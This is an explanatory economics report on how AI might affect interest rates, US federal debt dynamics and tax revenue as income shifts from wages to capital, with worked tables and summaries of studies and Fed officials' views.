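| Days around budget news | +0.23 points |
| Days around AI releases | −0.28 points |
| Days around Fed meetings | −0.23 points |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the increase, but that effect is not statistically significant. AI releases and Fed meetings account for none of it. The researchers call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, such as trade barriers and geopolitical tension, because neutral rates appear to have risen in many countries.

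Three-day windows may miss much of what investors learn about AI, because they may learn it gradually, from company earnings or from using it at work. Longer windows catch more of the reaction but also more unrelated news. The study of AI releases deals with unrelated news partly by controlling for economic surprises and stock market volatility, and its results for faster-than-expected progress still hold for long-term bonds.

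Deficits affect yields more than they affect the neutral rate. During the budget windows, the ten-year yield rose 0.65 percentage points in total, while CBO's ten-year-ahead projection of the debt ratio rose about 20 points over the same years. That is roughly 0.03 points of yield for each point of debt, the top of the range SIEPR cites. The neutral rate rose only 0.003 to 0.015 points for each point of debt. The difference suggests that yields rose mostly because investors wanted a larger premium for holding long-term bonds, rather than because they expected permanently higher short-term rates.

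Several other forces also pushed yields up in 2026. Attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz kept oil expensive, and the Fed raised interest rates in September to control inflation. The federal government was borrowing about $2 trillion a year. According to Ma, six large technology companies were on course to invest $870 billion in 2026, up from $470 billion in 2025. Only this investment comes from AI, and it would raise the demand for capital whether or not it eventually pays off.

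### The Federal Reserve's disagreement over AI

Fed officials disagree about whether AI will raise the neutral rate, as Christensen and Rudebusch describe.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argued in 2026 that AI will raise long-run interest rates. He expects companies to invest heavily to take advantage of AI, and households to save less because they expect higher wages. He had already modestly raised his estimate of the long-run rate in 2025 because productivity was growing faster.

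Fed chair Kevin Warsh and Stephen Miran, a Fed governor in 2025, disagree. They argue that AI lowers production costs and lets the economy produce more, so the Fed can keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation.

Barr and Warsh both expect AI to raise productivity, so much of their disagreement is about timing. A data center adds to demand for workers, chips and electricity as soon as construction starts, but it adds to supply only when businesses use it to produce more. If spending comes first, Barr's view fits the early years of a boom better. Warsh's view holds only if supply stays ahead of spending, including extra spending by people who expect AI to make them richer.

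So far the data center boom has come with high inflation, though war and tariffs make it hard to say how much AI contributed. Xinhua reported that on December 2, 2026, traders were almost certain the Fed would raise rates by another quarter point the following week. An increase would not settle the dispute, because the Fed can raise rates to fight temporary inflation without changing its view of the neutral rate.

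The fall in yields around AI releases seems to favor Warsh and Miran, but it could equally come from greater saving or safer government debt rather than the lower production costs on which they base their argument. Fed officials also disagree about fiscal policy. Christopher Waller, another governor, warned in 2024 that deficits would push the neutral rate up, while Miran argued in 2025 that tariffs and other recent policies were pushing it down.

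### A modest gain, a boom or another cause?

Investors may already expect AI to raise productivity growth modestly. CBO's rule is that interest rates rise about as much as productivity growth, so an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth would raise the real rate by about 0.3 points. That increase would be too small to detect reliably, because the four estimates of the neutral rate that Christensen and Rudebusch use differ by about a percentage point.

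An AI productivity boom would add 0.5 to 1.5 points under the same rule, and the actual rise of 1.16 points is within that range. But the rise began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and most of it had happened by the end of 2023. AI releases then pushed the estimates down. Either investors did not expect a boom, or they expected one that would lower interest rates.

The evidence up to 2025 therefore points mainly to another cause, which researchers haven't identified. The evidence for 2026 is weaker, because both event studies end before that year's rapid AI advances and before the ten-year yield climbed above 5 percent. Investors could have started to expect a boom after the studies ended. If so, TIPS yields should have risen around the major AI releases of 2026, and not only when oil prices jumped or the budget outlook worsened.

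## What would growth of 10 percent a year do to debt?

If growth unexpectedly jumped from 2 to 10 percent a year, a government with debt equal to a year's GDP could see its debt ratio fall by about 30 percentage points, even if it paid 10 percent interest on all new borrowing. But that fall would happen only once. Afterwards the ratio would depend on interest rates and the primary balance, and in many cases it would rise again.

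Official projections don't cover growth this fast. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Presentation to TBAC* (2026), prepared for the investors who advise it on borrowing, compares growth forecasts through 2028 from CBO, the White House and large bond dealers. The highest is the White House's 3.5 percent for 2026. The numbers below are therefore calculated from the debt equation, not forecasts, and hold only under the assumptions stated with them.

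### How a surprise boom shrinks old debt

Most government bonds pay a fixed rate until they fall due. If growth jumps, the government keeps paying the old rate on these bonds while GDP grows much faster.

Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP at an interest rate of 2 percent, and its economy grows by 2 percent a year. Its primary balance is zero and prices are stable, so the ratio of debt to GDP doesn't change. Growth then jumps to 10 percent and stays there, and lenders immediately demand 10 percent on new bonds. Each year the government refinances one-sixth of the remaining old debt and borrows to pay the interest.

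In the first year the debt grows by 2 percent and GDP by 10 percent, so the debt-to-GDP ratio falls from 100 percent to 93 percent (102 ÷ 110). The ratio falls by less each following year as new bonds replace old ones.

| Years after the jump | Average interest rate on the debt | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 93% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 83% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 77% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 72% |
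| Eventually | 10% | 70% |

When the rate on new debt equals the growth rate, a short formula gives the total:

one-off fall = starting ratio × (new rate − old rate) ÷ (growth rate + share of old debt refinanced each year)

The fall here is 100 × 0.08 ÷ (0.10 + 0.167), or 30 points. It would be 60 points if growth were 30 percent a year and the interest rate on new debt were also 30 percent. Chow and colleagues reserve the term transformative AI for growth above 30 percent a year.

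This gain comes at bondholders' expense. Once new bonds pay 10 percent, nobody will pay full price for an old one that pays 2 percent. In this example, the old bonds lose 30 percent of their market value. If the losses ruined banks or pension funds and the government rescued them, the rescue would cost the government some of what it had gained.

### Why the maturity of the debt matters

The longer a government has locked in its old interest rates, the more it gains from a surprise. Every other assumption in the table stays the same.

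| Average maturity | Share of old debt refinanced each year | One-off fall in the debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | all | 7 points |
| 3 years | one-third | 18 points |
| 6 years | one-sixth | 30 points |
| 10 years | one-tenth | 40 points |
| 15 years | one-fifteenth | 48 points |

The six-year row is close to the situation in the United States. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the average maturity of marketable federal debt was 71 months in September 2025, near its highest level in 26 years.

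However, maturities vary widely around the average. About 33 percent of the debt was due within a year, up from 24 percent in 2014, while 18 percent had more than ten years to run. A few very long bonds raise the average without protecting the rest of the debt. Under the same assumptions, the actual mix gives a one-off fall of about 26 points instead of 30, if each group of bonds falls due around the middle of its range.

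The Federal Reserve's bond holdings reduce the gain a little further. The Fed owned about $4.5 trillion of Treasury debt in July 2026 and had bought some of it by creating bank reserves. It pays banks an overnight interest rate on those reserves, so when rates rise it has less profit to hand to the Treasury. U.S. Treasury figures imply that about $1.1 trillion of the debt is in effect overnight borrowing, which would lower the one-off fall by roughly a point.

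Other governments would also have to refinance quickly. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026) projects that 78 percent of borrowing by OECD governments in 2026 will replace existing debt.

### What new borrowing would do

Once the old bonds have matured, the debt ratio depends on the primary balance and the interest rate on new debt. The next table continues the six-year example with growth of 10 percent a year. It shows the debt ratio after 30 years and where it is heading.

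| Real rate on new debt | No primary deficit | Primary deficit of 2.5% of GDP | Primary deficit of 8% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21%, falling toward zero | 63%, falling toward 55% | 154%, leveling off near 176% |
| 10% | 70%, stable | 145%, rising 2.5 points a year | 310%, rising 8 points a year |
| 15% | 224%, rising ever faster | 377%, rising ever faster | 716%, rising ever faster |

The debt ratio stabilizes in only four of the nine cases. If the interest rate on new debt is 5 percent, the ratio eventually stabilizes with any of these deficits, though a deficit of 8 percent leaves it well above its starting point. At 10 percent, the ratio stabilizes only if the government has no primary deficit. At 15 percent, the government would need a lasting primary surplus to stabilize the ratio, about 4.5 percent of GDP if its debt equals 100 percent of GDP. The largest ratios in the table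 are unrealistic, because lenders would demand still higher rates or stop lending long before a government owed seven times its GDP.

The middle cell is the closest to today's US budget. It assumes a primary deficit near the present 2.6 percent of GDP and an interest rate that rises as much as growth. After 30 years, the government would owe 145 percent of GDP with the boom and 175 percent without it. The one-off fall in old debt accounts for the whole difference, and the extra 8 points of annual growth do not lower the debt ratio any further.

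In the middle case, the debt ratio falls to 90 percent after four years, then rises and passes 100 percent again in the twelfth year. With 15 percent interest on new debt and no primary deficit, it falls to 84 percent before rising, and also passes 100 percent in the twelfth year. A government that took the early decline as proof that its debt problem was over might cut taxes just as the ratio was about to rise again.

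Economic theory doesn't settle which row is most likely. The Ramsey rule, with impatience of 1 percent, gives a real rate of about 11 percent when γ is 1 and 22 percent when γ is 2. In Maresca's first model, the formula for the period after AI arrives gives an interest rate about one percentage point above the growth rate, although the text gives a rate of about 35 percent for growth of 30 percent. Models in which people save more because they fear for their incomes fit the 5 percent row better, or give even lower rates.

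The primary balance is just as uncertain. Federal revenue was 17.3 percent of GDP in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Treasury. If that share fell by about a third and spending grew as fast as the economy, the primary deficit would be about 8 percent of GDP.

The US government could also pay off its entire debt before the end of the second decade of transformative growth, even at an interest rate of 10 percent, if noninterest spending stayed at its planned inflation-adjusted amount and revenue stayed at its present share of GDP. Noninterest spending is now about a fifth of GDP. After ten years of transformative growth, GDP would be more than twice as large as in CBO's baseline, so the planned spending would be about 9 percent of GDP and the government would have a primary surplus of about 8 percent. To run that surplus, Congress would have to leave almost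 all the new revenue unspent while the economy doubled in size.

### What if investors see the boom coming?

The 30-point gain depends on investors being surprised by the rise in interest rates. If they expect rates of 10 percent in a few years, they won't lend at 2 percent today for any longer than that.

Suppose everyone learns that growth will jump to 10 percent five years from now. One-year loans still cost 2 percent until then, but investors will buy a longer bond only if it pays as much as a series of one-year loans, first at 2 percent and later at 10. For bonds with the same six-year average maturity, the rate rises to a little over 4 percent when the news breaks and reaches 8 percent one year before the boom. By the fifth year, the government's interest bill has more than doubled relative to GDP, though growth and tax revenue haven't changed.

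| What investors expect, and what happens | Debt ratio after five years | Eventual debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| They expect no boom, but it arrives in year five | 100% | 70% |
| They expect the boom, and it arrives in year five | 106% | 89% |
| They expect the boom, but it never comes | 106% | 118% |

A boom foreseen five years ahead therefore lowers the ratio by 11 points instead of 30. With ten years' warning, the ratio would fall by only 4 points, because the government would have refinanced most of its old bonds before growth picked up.

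Expecting a boom that never came would be worse than never expecting one. In the last row, investors realize after five years that they were wrong, and the government can again sell new bonds at 2 percent. But it must keep paying much higher rates on the bonds it has already sold until they fall due. Assuming that everyone is certain of the boom exaggerates the damage, though even a moderate expectation would raise borrowing costs.

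Short-term debt has the opposite risks from long-term debt. If one-year rates stayed low until a boom began, a government that borrowed only for a year at a time would gain little from a surprise boom and lose nothing if an expected boom never came. One-year rates do stay low in Maresca's first model when only growth expectations matter. Before AI arrives, the one-year rate is about 3 percent, while the 30-year rate is between 5.7 and 7.2 percent, depending on the forecast of when AI will come.

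Most of that protection disappears if households also compete to own capital before AI takes over their work. Thirty-year rates are then about 12 percent. Under the forecast that spreads AI's likely arrival over more years, one-year rates are about 10 percent, so short-term borrowing is still slightly cheaper than long-term borrowing. Under the forecast that expects AI sooner, one-year rates are about 16 percent, so short-term borrowing costs more. These rates are probably an upper limit, because households in the same model save around 80 percent of national output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

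Bond prices up to 2025 gave little sign that investors expected transformative growth, so a government with long-term debt might still get much of the surprise gain, though probably not all of it. Growth would probably pass through 4 and 6 percent on its way to 10, and investors would demand higher rates as soon as they noticed. Rates also respond to the spending that comes before a boom. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* listed stronger economic activity and the borrowing that goes with it among the reasons markets had, since August 2026, come to expect higher interest rates.

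### How rising or falling prices would change the result

The examples so far assume stable prices. Most government debt is nominal, meaning the government owes a fixed number of dollars. Unexpected inflation therefore makes the debt easier to repay, and unexpected deflation makes it harder.

Elon Musk expects AI to cause deflation. He predicts that within about three years, the output of goods and services will grow faster than the money supply (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*). Prices would then fall, interest rates would go to zero, and the debt would become "a smaller problem than it is."

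Falling prices alone would make the debt a bigger problem. The table shows the surprise boom with six-year debt again, but now prices start to change at a steady rate just as growth jumps to 10 percent. Lenders had expected stable prices and demand a real rate of 10 percent on new debt.

| Change in prices each year | Growth of nominal GDP | One-off fall in the debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5% | 15.5% | 42 points |
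| None | 10% | 30 points |
| Fall of 5% | 4.5% | 12 points |
| Fall of 7.3% | 2% | none |

In the last row, output grows 10 percent a year, but prices fall so fast that nominal GDP grows no faster than the old debt, so the boom does not reduce that debt as a share of GDP.

This problem is worse if Musk's explanation for deflation is right. Suppose the money supply grows by 4 percent a year and people spend each dollar as often as before. Total spending, and therefore nominal GDP, grows by 4 percent whether output rises by 2 percent or by 10. Faster output growth then doesn't directly lower the debt ratio, so any benefit has to come from lower interest rates.

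Zero interest rates would help. With output growing by 10 percent and nominal GDP by 4 percent, prices would fall by about 5.5 percent a year. A nominal rate of zero would then mean a real rate of nearly 6 percent, still well below the growth rate. This is similar to the 5 percent row of the earlier table, where the debt ratio eventually stabilizes. But deflation alone wouldn't push rates to zero. If lenders wanted a real return of 10 percent, they would charge a nominal rate of 4 percent, and the benefit would vanish. Musk's conclusion therefore depends on investors accepting real returns far below the growth rate, and he doesn't explain why they would.

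The economists and investors Pringle cites generally expect AI to slow inflation rather than make prices fall. A central bank with an inflation target would also try to prevent deflation by creating more money. If it succeeded, nominal GDP would grow along with output, and the government would keep the gain on its old bonds.

Inflation-indexed bonds would change these results only slightly in the United States, where they make up 7 percent of marketable debt. Their real interest rate is fixed, so the government gains from a surprise jump in growth just as it does with ordinary bonds. Unlike with ordinary bonds, however, the government owes more on them when prices rise. With inflation of 5 percent, this would reduce the 12 extra points in the table by about one. Deflation lowers what the government owes on indexed bonds, but GAO notes that the Treasury must repay at least the original principal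 at maturity. A recently issued indexed bond therefore gives it little relief from falling prices.

Floating-rate notes, another 2 percent of the debt, pay a rate linked to three-month Treasury bills. Bills make up about 22 percent of the debt and mature within a year. The government would have to pay the new, higher rates on all of this debt almost at once. That also limits how much it could gain from inflation, since lenders would soon demand higher rates to compensate.

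### When higher GDP doesn't help the government

The debt equation compares debt with GDP, but a government pays its debts from taxes. GDP therefore indicates a government's ability to pay only while the government can collect a fairly steady share of it in taxes.

Foreign ownership could break this link. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers a country behind the technological frontier, where foreigners own some of the machines and AI systems and receive the income from them. Suppose such a country owes 100 percent of its GDP, its GDP doubles, and 60 percent of the additional output goes to foreign owners. The debt ratio falls to 50 percent, but debt is still 71 percent of the income that residents receive. The government could tax profits before they left the country, if the owners couldn't shift them elsewhere. The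 paper points out that residents would be in the same position if an autonomous AI system, rather than foreigners, kept the income.

Domestic income may be hard to tax too. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that transformative AI could erode the two main tax bases, labor income and human consumption. A country could then have too little revenue to pay the interest on its debt even while its debt ratio falls.

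Measured growth could also give a false picture of the debt if the price of AI services collapsed. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their money on AI services, the price halves in a year, and they buy twice as much. The rest of the economy doesn't change. Statisticians would count the additional services as output, and the usual US method would show real GDP growth of 7.6 percent. But people spend the same amount as before, so nominal GDP doesn't grow.

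If the government pays 2 percent on its debt, the debt-to-GDP ratio rises from 100 to 102 percent that year. Someone who put 7.6 percent growth and 2 percent interest into the debt equation would wrongly predict a fall to 95 percent, because they would be combining real growth with a nominal interest rate. The price index for GDP has fallen by about 7 percent, so the real interest rate is nearly 10 percent, even though the prices of food, housing and everything else the government's taxpayers buy have stayed the same.

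## Would tax revenue keep up if income moves from wages to capital?

If AI moved income from workers to the owners of companies and machines, US tax revenue would probably still rise in dollars but could fall as a share of GDP. The federal government collects less from most capital income (profits, dividends, rents and gains on assets) than it would if well-paid workers earned the same amount in wages. The effect on the debt depends on who the owners are, what kind of profits they earn, and whether they earn them in the country that owes the debt.

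### What governments tax

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, reports that individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of US federal revenue in 2024. It describes both as taxes on labor income, but individuals also pay income tax on dividends, interest and capital gains. Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* cites data from Congress that put labor's share of federal tax revenue lower, at about three-quarters. The difference suggests that taxes on individuals' capital income supply a little under a tenth of federal revenue.

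The table shows what the government collected from October 2025 to April 2026, based on the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

| Source | Amount | Share of revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | $1,760 billion | 53% | +5% |
| Payroll taxes | $1,071 billion | 32% | +5% |
| Corporate income taxes | $197 billion | 6% | −23% |
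| Customs duties | $190 billion | 6% | +220% |
| Other | $102 billion | 3% | +5% |

Most other rich countries also tax labor much more heavily than capital, according to *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues). But nearly all of them have a national value-added tax, which the United States lacks. People pay it when they spend their income, whether that income comes from work or investments. This makes revenue somewhat less dependent on wages, although owners of capital who save their profits can put off paying the tax for decades.

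### Why a dollar of profit often yields less tax

The top US tax rates don't explain the gap. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists them as 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. If a company earns $100, pays $21 in corporate tax and immediately distributes the other $79, a top-bracket shareholder owes about $19 more. The total is about $40, compared with $37 in income tax on $100 of wages.

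But companies and shareholders can often delay or avoid part of this tax. The table shows roughly what the government would collect, discounted to today's value at 5 percent a year. It leaves out payroll, state and estate taxes.

| What happens to $100 of income | Federal income tax |
|---|---|
| An employer pays it as wages to someone in the top bracket | $37 |
| A company earns it as profit and distributes the rest at once | $40 |
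| The company keeps the rest, and the shareholder sells the stock after 20 years | $28 |
| The company keeps the rest, and the shareholder holds the stock until death | $21 |

Shareholders owe tax on a gain only when they sell. If they die first, their heirs pay tax only on later gains. Someone who inherits stock worth $500 that her father bought for $100 can sell it immediately and owe no income tax on the $400 gain. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments also shelter a lot of capital income.

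Companies can reduce their tax by writing off investments. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips and deducts the full cost at once, saving $21 in tax. The chips bring in $110 the next year and then wear out. The company pays $23.10 in tax on that income, which is worth $21 today if investors require a 10 percent return. The two amounts cancel, so the government collects nothing from an investment that earns only the required return. If the chips brought in $150 instead, the government would gain about $7.60 in today's value. Immediate write-offs therefore exempt ordinary returns from corporate tax but not unusually high profits.

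Write-offs may already be reducing corporate tax receipts, which fell 15 percent in fiscal year 2025. The Fiscal Times (2025) reports that CBO partly blamed that year's tax law, which restored immediate write-offs for most equipment. Receipts fell another 24 percent, or $86 billion, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 (The Fiscal Times, *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). Profits grew meanwhile, rising 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

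A fast-growing AI industry could keep its taxable profits low for a long time by spending its income on more data centers. Brookings, a Washington research organization, describes a hypothetical economy in which AI systems run AI companies and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little profit to tax. The government might collect more once the companies stopped expanding, but it would have to pay interest on its debt in the meantime.

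Profits are also much easier to move abroad than wages. A company can, for example, transfer its patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

### A 15 percent tax rate on AI's capital income

Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would collect about 15 percent of the capital income that AI generates. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, and all households together pay 20.6 percent. These averages include payroll and corporate taxes as well as income tax.

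The estimate treats two kinds of capital income separately. One is income from new investments that earn only the return investors require. CBO puts the tax rate on this income at about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings and other structures, and Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent as a rough average.

For existing assets and unusually high profits, they combine the 21 percent corporate rate with a tax of 9 percent on shareholders' gains. That 9 percent is about a third of the average rate for the richest fifth, to allow for delayed sales and gains that escape tax at death. Together the two taxes take 28 percent:

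1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 0.28

Dynan and colleagues assume that capital income from AI would be split evenly between the two kinds, which gives an average tax rate of 19 percent. They lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

The even split is a guess, and the estimated tax rate depends heavily on it. If all of AI's capital income came from unusually high profits, the same method would give a rate of about 22 percent, close to the average for rich households. If it all came from ordinary returns on new equipment, the rate would be about 5 percent.

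The comparison with 25.9 percent may also understate the gap between tax rates on wages and capital, because a highly paid worker pays a higher rate on an additional dollar of wages than on her income as a whole.

### How much the distribution of gains changes the debt

Dynan and colleagues estimate that half a point of extra productivity growth from AI would lower the federal debt ratio in 2056 by 39 percentage points if all incomes rose in proportion. The reduction would be 49 points if the gains went only to the richest fifth of households, as both wages and capital income.

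Gains that go to richer households would raise more revenue because these households pay higher average tax rates. Some of their extra wages would be above the limit for Social Security tax, but the extra income tax would more than make up for that. By 2056, with GDP 16 percent higher, taxing the gains at 25.9 rather than 20.6 percent would bring in an extra 0.7 percent of GDP a year. Higher Medicaid spending would offset a little of this, because fewer people would earn too much to qualify.

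Faster growth reduces debt less if workers get none of the gains. In another scenario, productivity growth rises by one percentage point, and GDP is 35 percent higher after 30 years. Six percent of workers lose their jobs, and all the additional income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. The debt ratio again falls by 49 points, even though growth rises by twice as much. If the richest fifth received these gains partly as wages and partly as capital income, the ratio would fall by 94 points, to about 81 percent, which is below its present level.

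The table compares these results. The two figures marked "about" are rough estimates that scale the others up or down.

| Who receives the additional income | Fall in the debt ratio with 0.5 points of extra productivity growth | With 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| All households, in proportion to their income | 39 points | about 75 points |
| The richest fifth, as wages and capital income | 49 points | 94 points |
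| The richest fifth, as capital income only | about 25 points | 49 points |

The 45-point difference between the last two figures in the right-hand column builds up slowly. The annual cost to the government of taxing the gains at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent is 0.9 percent of GDP after ten years, 1.9 percent after 20, and 2.8 percent after 30.

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, say the largest debt reduction comes when AI puts people out of work and the gains go to the wealthiest. This comparison is misleading because that scenario has twice the growth of the others and still only ties for the largest reduction. With equal growth, shifting income from wages to capital makes the debt outlook worse. Their main conclusion, that the debt depends heavily on how the government taxes capital, still follows from the numbers.

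The effect on tax revenue also depends on which workers lose their jobs. Price and Suresh warn that replacing highly paid office workers would be especially costly, because the government collects much of its revenue from them. Dynan and colleagues point out that low-paid workers may pay an average income tax rate close to or below the rate on capital. Replacing them could leave tax revenue almost unchanged, before counting any benefits they claimed.

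### What a boom would bring in by 2030

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale estimated the effect on revenue over a shorter period, as summarized in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. If AI raised growth rapidly while workers' share of income fell, annual federal revenue would be up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) above CBO's baseline by 2030. The increase would be about twice as large if wages and capital income kept their 2026 shares.

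In the rapid scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year, according to Axios. If that pace began in 2027, GDP would be about 6 percent above CBO's baseline by 2030. With income moving from wages to capital, revenue would rise only a little more than half as much as GDP, and would fall by nearly half a percentage point as a share of GDP. If the wage and capital shares of income stayed fixed, revenue would roughly keep pace with GDP.

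Even the larger increase would cover only about a fifth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030. In the Yale model, revenue changes little if AI growth is slow.

Revenue growth would also depend on how AI changed pay inequality. It could be faster if AI raised the pay of top earners most, because more income would fall into high tax brackets, and slower if AI helped less skilled workers catch up.

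### When AI is too cheap to leave a profit

These estimates assume that the income workers lose goes to someone else. Price and Suresh also consider what happens if competition makes AI so cheap that its owners earn very little. They compare outcomes when AI replaces all workers and when it replaces 10 percent, varying in each case whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost.

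Suppose a law firm pays $100 in wages to have a contract drafted, and AI becomes able to do it for $5 of chips and electricity. A company with a monopoly on the AI could charge almost $100, so about $95 of former wages would become taxable profit. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition would push the price down to about $5. Most of the savings would eventually go to the law firm's clients through lower prices, and the government doesn't tax those savings.

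Price and Suresh find that when firms charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rate on labor. Dynan and colleagues' method suggests a smaller gap between the tax rates on monopoly profits and labor, because it also counts the tax shareholders pay.

When AI is cheap, the effect on tax revenue depends on what customers do with the money they save. If the law firm's clients spend the $95 elsewhere, it becomes someone else's wages or profits, which the government can tax. But displaced workers with no income also spend less. If total spending falls, companies cut prices. Nominal GDP and tax revenue can then shrink even if the economy produces as much as before, while the debt stays the same in dollars.

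New jobs for displaced workers would prevent most of the long-term loss to the budget. But Price and Suresh conclude that even if those jobs paid about as much as the old ones, the short-term damage to the budget would be comparable to that of a recession.

### Countries that import their AI

A country without large AI companies could lose more revenue than the United States. If a French bank replaces employees with an American AI service, part of what it used to pay in wages becomes profit for the American company. France can still tax the bank's additional profit, but it may be unable to tax the AI company's.

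Ieong and colleagues simulated an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under six scenarios. Total tax revenue over ten years was roughly flat with the most favorable assumptions and up to 15 percent lower with the least favorable. They caution that the results are not predictions and that countries differ in their tax systems and populations.

A loss at the upper end would be serious for an indebted country. If a government that normally collects a third of GDP in taxes received 15 percent less revenue every year, its annual primary deficit would widen by 5 percent of GDP. After ten years, the debt ratio would be about 50 percentage points higher, before additional interest, if GDP stayed on its previous path.

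### How far would workers' share of income have to fall?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that the danger to revenue is overstated. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of automation. It calculates that the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent in one year to reduce federal revenue. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the labor share would have to fall to about 21 percent.

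ITIF's model assumes that the government collects about 17 percent of GDP in taxes and 17 percent of labor income. Because the two rates are the same, the model reduces to a short formula, in which a five-point fall in the labor share counts as 0.05:

revenue = GDP × 17% × (1 − fall in the labor share)

A five-point fall therefore reduces revenue by 5 percent, which is slightly more than a typical year's growth in nominal GDP. But revenue can grow in dollars and still fall behind GDP and the cost of government. In ITIF's own example, revenue stays about the same in dollars but falls from 17 percent of GDP to about 16.2 percent, which worsens the debt ratio.

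But ITIF overstates this loss by assuming that the government collects nothing from income that moves to capital. The table shows how much revenue a five-point fall in the labor share would cost at different tax rates.

| Tax rate on lost wages | Tax rate on new capital income | Revenue lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | none | 0.85% of GDP |
| 17% | 15% | 0.1% of GDP |
| 25.9% | 15% | 0.55% of GDP |

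The last row would apply if the richest fifth of households lost the wages. Losing revenue worth 0.55 percent of GDP a year for 30 years would add about 16 points to the debt ratio before interest.

Most of the decline in the US labor share is recent. Fed governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). ITIF considers a large fall implausible because the share declined by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over 73 years, but that average includes decades before the decline began.

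| Quarter | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The 1960 figure comes from Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, the figures for 2000 and the first half of 2026 from Crosby, and the figure for late 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The series covers businesses outside farming, and ITIF's 57 percent probably comes from a different measure, so the latest figure doesn't mean that the labor share has nearly reached ITIF's 52 percent threshold. The changes over time are more useful. Since 2000 the share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year, and in the first three quarters of 2026 it fell by 1.1 points. Even at that faster pace, it would fall by only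 about 1.5 points a year, less than a third of the drop ITIF's test requires.

AI probably had little to do with most of the decline in workers' share of US income. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that even the recent productivity gains came before AI could have had much effect.

The decline in the labor share since 2000 also gives some support to ITIF's optimism. Labor's share has fallen by 11 points, yet federal revenue has shown no trend as a share of GDP over the past six decades. At the tax rates in the last two rows of the table, that fall would have reduced revenue by between 0.2 and 1.2 percent of GDP a year. Changes in tax law and the rising incomes of top earners could easily hide a loss of that size.

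But AI could weaken the budget even if the labor share fell gradually. In the scenario where all the gains go to capital and GDP is 35 percent higher after 30 years, the labor share would fall from 57 percent to about 42 percent, or somewhat lower after counting lost jobs. That is about half a percentage point a year, only slightly faster than the decline since 2000.

### What transformative growth would do to revenue

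Transformative growth could change the tax base much faster. Suppose GDP grows by 10 percent a year for ten years, prices are stable, and all the additional income goes to capital. Federal revenue starts at 17.3 percent of GDP, and the government keeps collecting the same amount from existing income. The table shows how revenue would change at different tax rates on the new income.

| Tax rate on additional income | Revenue after ten years, as a share of GDP | Increase in revenue |
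|---|---|---|
| 25.9% | 22.6% | 239% |
| 15% | 15.9% | 138% |
| 10% | 12.8% | 92% |
| 6% | 10.4% | 55% |

The lower rates may be more realistic in this case. An economy can grow this fast only by building huge numbers of new machines, and companies could write off most of the machines' cost immediately.

Even at 6 percent, the government would collect 55 percent more than before the boom, enough to eliminate today's primary deficit if spending rose only with prices. If noninterest spending kept pace with GDP instead, the primary deficit would widen from 2.6 percent of GDP to about 9.5 percent. At 10 percent growth, a deficit that size would eventually push debt above 200 percent of GDP even if the government paid only 5 percent interest.

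## How much more would governments have to spend?

An AI boom would create new costs for governments as well as new revenue. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash estimate in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) that side effects specific to AI could offset more than half of the improvement a strong boom would make to the US budget by 2036. Some of these effects reduce tax revenue, and others raise spending on retirees, displaced workers, interest and defense.

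The study, a working paper from Brookings, uses a model of the economy and the federal budget over ten years. It has four scenarios.

- In a traditional boom, productivity rises across the whole economy.
- In a labor-market scenario, AI also pushes people out of work.
- In a health scenario, AI improves medicine and people live longer.
- A composite scenario combines the other three.

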